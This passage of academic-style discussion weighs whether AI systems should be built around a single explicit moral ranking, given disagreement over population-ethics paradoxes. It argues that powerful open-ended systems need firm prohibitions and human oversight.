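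An explicit objective also stops officials from choosing a principle after they know who will benefit. Nokhiz and colleagues add that it is hard to align a system whose moral commitments keep shifting. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a single, consistently applied ranking may be the right target for high-stakes work under a fixed protocol, but that a system with many different users might need several. Newberry and Ord, who favour a parliament, admit that wanting to avoid cycles and wasteful sequences of choices pushes people back towards maximising a single quantity.

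Eckersley thought it irresponsible to build one answer to the paradoxes into a machine while people disagree so much about which answer is right. But a system that divides a budget makes some trade-off between small and large harms whether or not anyone writes it down. Eckersley's objection is stronger against general-purpose systems than against narrow ones. Software that schedules operations will never have to compare a trillion drab lives with a million excellent ones, and its managers can rule out the few bad options they foresee. A powerful system with an open-ended goal could find many options that nobody foresaw, including some where its goal goes badly wrong, so it needs firm prohibitions and human oversight more than a scheduling program does. Chappell keeps commonsense constraints because people can't trust their own calculations. The same reason applies to such a system if its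 moral judgements are as easily disturbed as those in these tests.
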